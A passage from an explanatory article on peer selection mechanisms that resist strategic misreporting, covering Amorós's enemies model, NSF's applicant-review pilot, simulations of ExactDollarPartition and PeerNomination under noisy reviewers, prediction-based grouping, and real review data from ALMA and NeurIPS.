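If 30 percent of people are needy, drawing a name at random selects a needy person 30 percent of the time. A random selector with three friends succeeds 66 percent of the time, but one with a single friend succeeds only 30 percent of the time. The vote on a pair succeeds at most 51 percent of the time, and in a balanced network of 30 people it succeeds at least 37 percent of the time, regardless of who is friends with whom.

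Amorós (2025), in *Eliciting the deserving winner in the presence of enemies*, gets a more positive result with weaker requirements. The setting is an international competition in which every country has one candidate and one juror. All the jurors know who deserves to win. Each juror most wants their own candidate to win, and may have one enemy whom they want to lose. Otherwise they prefer the deserving winner. The organiser knows who the enemies are.

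Choosing the deserving winner is possible if and only if, for any two candidates, there is a juror who represents neither and has neither as an enemy. The condition is necessary because, if no such juror exists for some pair, everybody's preferences could be the same whichever of the two deserves to win, so no mechanism could choose correctly in both cases. Three jurors without enemies are enough to satisfy the condition, but it fails if all but two of the jurors have the same enemy.

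The mechanism asks the jurors to speak in turn.

1. If a juror names their own candidate, the next juror speaks.
2. If a juror names their enemy, the enemy wins. A juror without an enemy can name any other candidate, who also wins.
3. If a juror with an enemy names a third candidate, a juror who is impartial between that candidate and the enemy chooses between them.
4. If everyone before the last juror has named their own candidate, the last juror's choice wins, even if it is their own candidate.

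The order of the last few jurors must meet further conditions. Jurors do not always do best by being honest. The mechanism works only if they reason backwards from the last stage and correctly predict what the others will do.

Both models have a single winner and assume that everybody agrees on who deserves to win, so neither fits a funder with thirty grants to award. Grouping doesn't help the funder with undeclared relationships.

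For those cases, Olckers and Walsh describe other defences. If an expert can check some of the reports, the organisers can audit a sample and punish false ones. They can also pay for honesty without checking. In one method, participants evaluate their peers and predict others' evaluations, and the organisers calculate payments so that honest answers earn the most on average if everyone else is honest. The payment would still have to be worth more to a reviewer than helping a friend win a grant.

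## How well the selected sets match the best candidates

Choosing winners at random also gives nobody a reason to misreport, so an organiser will want to know how many of the best candidates a mechanism selects. Aziz and colleagues measured this in 2019 with simulations modelled on a pilot at the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

### A bonus for agreeing with everyone else

NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals* describes the pilot, which covered the October 2013 deadline of a programme on sensors. NSF hoped to cut the cost of its review panels by making applicants review the proposals.

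1. NSF sorts the proposals by subfield into groups of about 25 to 40.
2. Each applicant ranks seven other proposals from their own group, in the order in which they expect the whole group to rank them. Anyone who misses the 30-day deadline is out of the competition.
3. A first place earns six points and a last place none. A proposal's score is its total divided by 42, the most it could get.
4. Applicants whose rankings match the overall ranking get a bonus for their own proposal, worth up to about two places.

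The size of the bonus is

B = 2a × (24 − Q)/24,

where a is the average gap between neighbouring scores and Q adds up how many positions each of the seven proposals is away from its place in the overall ranking. With seven proposals, Q is at most 24.

This method is not strategyproof, because applicants' reviews affect their own scores. Aziz and colleagues compare it to Keynes's beauty contest, in which people win by guessing what others will choose. A reviewer who sees merit in an unusual proposal but expects others to dislike it raises their own score by ranking it low.

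The bonus doesn't reliably prevent sabotage either. Suppose a group has 30 proposals and a reviewer's honest ranking would match the overall one exactly. Swapping the first and fourth proposals raises Q from 0 to 6, which lowers the reviewer's own score by half a gap. But the proposal that drops to fourth loses 3/42 of a point, which is more than two gaps. A reviewer who was just behind it can overtake it, as long as the proposal that moved up is still far behind. Aziz and colleagues point out that without the bonus, reviewers could mark down rivals without lowering their own scores.

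According to *A radical change in peer review*, a short news summary, NSF's pilot saved money, its reviews seemed about as good as the agency's usual ones, and officials were considering whether to expand it. Reviewers could still have ranked tactically while writing good reviews.

### Simulated reviewers

NSF's pilot had 131 proposals in four groups. Aziz and colleagues simulate 130 candidates, with 15 to 35 winners, 5 to 15 reviews per person and three to six groups, and run each setting 1,000 times. Selecting 30 winners comes close to NSF's general acceptance rate of about 20 percent. The simulations match the pilot's size but not its structure, because NSF's applicants reviewed proposals from their own group, whereas partition mechanisms require them to review proposals from other groups.

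The simulations assume one true ranking of the candidates. Each reviewer sees a distorted version of it, drawn from a *Mallows model*, where the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d. Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and φ is a noise level between 0 and 1. At φ = 0 everyone sees the true ranking, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. With three candidates and φ = 0.5, a reviewer sees the correct order 38 percent of the time and the exact reverse 5 percent of the time.

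Reviewers then honestly rank the candidates assigned to them. A reviewer with seven candidates gives seven points to the first and one to the last, and ExactDollarPartition then scales these points.

Aziz and colleagues compare the winners with the true top k and with the people the ordinary top-k rule would select from the same reviews.

### About one candidate in thirty

ExactDollarPartition did better than Partition, which gives each group a preset number of winners.

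| Measure | ExactDollarPartition compared with Partition |
|---|---|
| Top candidates selected, on average | 0.5 to 5 percent more |
| Standard deviation | 3 to 25 percent lower |
| Worst runs | Up to 25 percent better |

In the setting closest to the pilot, with 30 winners and four groups, the average gain was about one candidate, measured against the top-k rule's choices. ExactDollarPartition selected about one more weaker candidate than the top-k rule did, and up to two more in the worst runs. That is a small loss in quality in exchange for strategyproofness. The comparison also favors the top-k rule, because the simulated reviewers are honest even when lying would help them.

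Credible Subset did about as well as the top-k rule whenever it selected anyone. But its results got worse with more reviews per person, because it became more likely to select nobody. With 30 winners, that chance can reach 14 percent at five reviews per person and 33 percent at fifteen. The two raffles did worse than ExactDollarPartition in every setting.

### Why the shares help, and why they don't help more

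In the earlier example with 18 people, fixing two seats per group would have given two of the six places to people with no points. ExactDollarPartition did better entirely because it based each group's number of seats on the reviews. The shares were already whole numbers, so the rounding lottery had no effect.

Random groups are often lopsided, though rarely that badly. If 130 candidates are split at random into four groups, each group gets 7.5 of the best 30 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. Partition gives each group seven or eight fixed seats, so it would miss an average of about 3.4 of the best 30 even if every review were perfect.

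ExactDollarPartition corrects only a small part of this imbalance in the simulations, and the scoring seems to be the reason. With seven reviews, the best candidate can receive at most 7 × 7/28 = 1.75 points and the worst receives 0.25. One point is worth 0.23 of a seat. The best candidate therefore adds 0.40 of a seat to the group's share but needs a whole one, while the worst adds 0.06 and needs none. If one of the best 30 takes the place of somebody else in a group, the group's share rises by only about 0.17 of a seat on average. By a rough estimate, this reduces the number of top candidates missed from 3.4 to about 2.9, which is in line with the small gains that Aziz and colleagues measured. (The estimates in this paragraph and the previous one are not in their paper.)

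Scores that favour the top more strongly would make the shares respond more, but a single candidate could then earn the group more than one seat. If seven reviewers all give their whole point to one candidate, that candidate adds 1.6 seats to the group's share but can fill only one. The remaining 0.6 of a seat goes to the rest of the group, however weak they are. No single candidate can cause this under the scoring in the simulations, where each adds at most 0.40 of a seat.

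The simulations used only one rounding lottery, AllocationFromShares. Any other would have produced the same averages, though the spread around them could differ. The number of top candidates selected is a total across groups, and each group's contribution depends only on how many seats it gets, which has the same odds under every rounding lottery.

### Real reviewers disagree much more

Aziz and colleagues found that noise made almost no difference until φ reached 0.95. However, Lev, Mattei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Peer Selection with Noisy Assessments* that φ = 0.5, the level used for the main results, is very mild. When reviewers pick the best three of nine candidates at that level, few make even one mistake. They become reasonably likely to get two of the three wrong only when φ is about 0.95.

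The 2019 simulations use a Mallows model to distort the ranking of all 130 candidates, which mostly mixes up candidates who are close together. At φ = 0.5, adjacent candidates in the true ranking swap places a third of the time, while candidates ten places apart swap only 0.4 percent of the time. Each of a reviewer's seven candidates is typically about 16 places from the next, and the reviewer would put only about 5 percent of these neighbouring pairs in the wrong order.

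In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same papers. The committees' average scores for 166 papers had a correlation of 0.55. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* infers from this that the noise in a single review has 2.45 times the variance of the papers' actual quality. At that noise level, a reviewer ranking seven random papers would put about 42 percent of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50 percent by chance. In a Mallows model with 130 candidates, that corresponds to a φ of about 0.97.

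If grant reviewers disagree as much as these committees did, the 2019 results apply to reviewers who are far more accurate than real ones. The assumption that there is one true ranking is also doubtful. In 2021, each NeurIPS committee chose between 25 and 29 of the shared papers for special presentations, and the committees agreed on only three.

### Giving up the exact number of winners

*PeerNomination* (2020) avoids lopsided groups by not using groups at all. It decides on each candidate separately.

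1. Multiply the number of reviews per person by the fraction of candidates who should win. With 120 candidates, 25 places and nine reviews, this gives 1.875.
2. Each reviewer nominates that many candidates. In the example, a reviewer's first choice always counts as a nomination, and the second choice counts with probability 0.875.
3. Select everyone whom at least half of their reviewers nominate.

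People can't affect their own result, since it depends only on their reviewers' nominations and a threshold fixed in advance. But the number of winners may not equal k. Suppose three people compete for one place, and each puts a different person first. Each then wins with probability 2/3, independently of the others. There is about a 4 percent chance that nobody wins and about a 30 percent chance that all three do.

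With more candidates, the number selected is usually closer to the target. For 130 candidates, 30 places and nine reviews, the mechanism selects slightly more than 27 people on average if the reviews are accurate. Letting each reviewer nominate another 0.13 of a candidate raises the average to about 30. The organisers have to choose this adjustment before they see the reviews. If they chose it afterwards to reach the target, a reviewer could improve their own chances by reducing the number of other winners, because the organisers would then lower the bar for everyone.

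In simulations with 120 candidates and φ = 0.5, PeerNomination selected more of the true top k than ExactDollarPartition, except with five reviews per person. Part of this advantage could come from selecting more than k people, though the average excess was usually less than one person. The 2020 paper therefore also reports a comparison in which ExactDollarPartition selected the same number of winners as PeerNomination had just selected. PeerNomination still did better overall, except with five reviews per person.

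PeerNomination performs poorly when reviewers are noisy. Reviewers who disagree spread their nominations over more candidates, so few candidates reach the threshold. In the 2023 journal version of *PeerNomination*, the mechanism selected only about a quarter as many people as it should have when most reviewers ranked at random.

The later version that gives less weight to reviewers who seem unreliable has to control who reviews whom. Otherwise, if a reviews b and both review c, b can make a's reviews seem unreliable by contradicting a about c, which reduces the weight of a's opinion of b. Lev and colleagues prevent this by splitting the participants into two halves, each of which reviews only people in the other half. Two people who review the same candidate are then always in the same half, so neither can review the other.

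The 2023 paper compares the mechanisms in simulations with 25 places and nine reviews per person. Some of the simulated reviewers are *contrarian*, meaning their rankings tend towards the reverse of the true ranking.

| Reviewers | Top candidates found by the weighted version |
|---|---|
| All accurate | 4 percent fewer than the unweighted version, but more than ExactDollarPartition |
| 80 percent random | 2.28 times as many as the unweighted version |
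| 30 percent contrarian | About 20 percent more than ExactDollarPartition |
| 40 percent contrarian, same number of winners | 34 percent more than ExactDollarPartition |

ExactDollarPartition did better when reviewers were accurate and the number of winners was the same, so the weights are useful mainly if an organiser expects many careless or hostile reviewers. The weighted version may not have been strategyproof in these comparisons, because they put participants into four groups to suit ExactDollarPartition. This probably matters little for the accuracy figures, since the weighted version did slightly better when participants were split into two halves.

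ExactDollarPartition can't easily adopt the same weights, because with three or more groups a reviewer may again be able to discredit one of their own reviewers. With only two equal groups, the shares would be fixed.

The weighted version also loses house monotonicity. In a small example from the 2023 paper, raising the target number of winners makes the reviewers' nominations disagree, and the mechanism selects nobody.

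### Using a prediction to form the groups

Another way to avoid lopsided groups is to predict who the strongest candidates are, perhaps from expert advice. One mechanism by Cembrano and colleagues (2025) uses such a prediction to select k people. It forms k groups, each with exactly one predicted winner, and selects one person from each. A purely random split would leave about 37 percent of the groups with none of the k best candidates when k is large.

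If the prediction is right and k is large, the mechanism selects people who together hold almost as many nominations as the k most popular people. If the prediction is wrong, the selected people still hold about 63 percent as many on average. Between these cases, the guarantee declines gradually as the prediction gets worse. For example, if the predicted people hold 90 percent of the highest possible number of nominations, the selected people hold nearly 90 percent.

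These guarantees are for the worst case and concern nominations, so they can't be compared directly with the simulated percentages. The prediction must also not depend on the current reviews, as with any attempt to balance the groups.

### Evidence from real reviews

The ALMA observatory already has astronomers who apply for telescope time rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* reports that over five cycles and more than 8,000 proposals, the results followed the same broad trends as those of the earlier expert panels. The applicants also disagreed with one another about as much as panel members had before discussing the proposals. However, ALMA began hiding applicants' names when it introduced this system, so it is hard to tell which change had which effect.

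Such figures can show whether applicants judge much as experts do, but not how many of the best proposals win. The large AI conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL also ask authors who submit a paper to provide a reviewer from among themselves. The ESRC's scheme with two pools of applicants is more like the mechanisms tested in the simulations, but its budgets are fixed, so there are no fractional shares to round.

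The 2023 PeerNomination paper notes that the field lacks analysis of real-world data. Testing a mechanism at a major conference would require an independent panel to agree on a ranking of thousands of papers, and even that ranking would be subjective.
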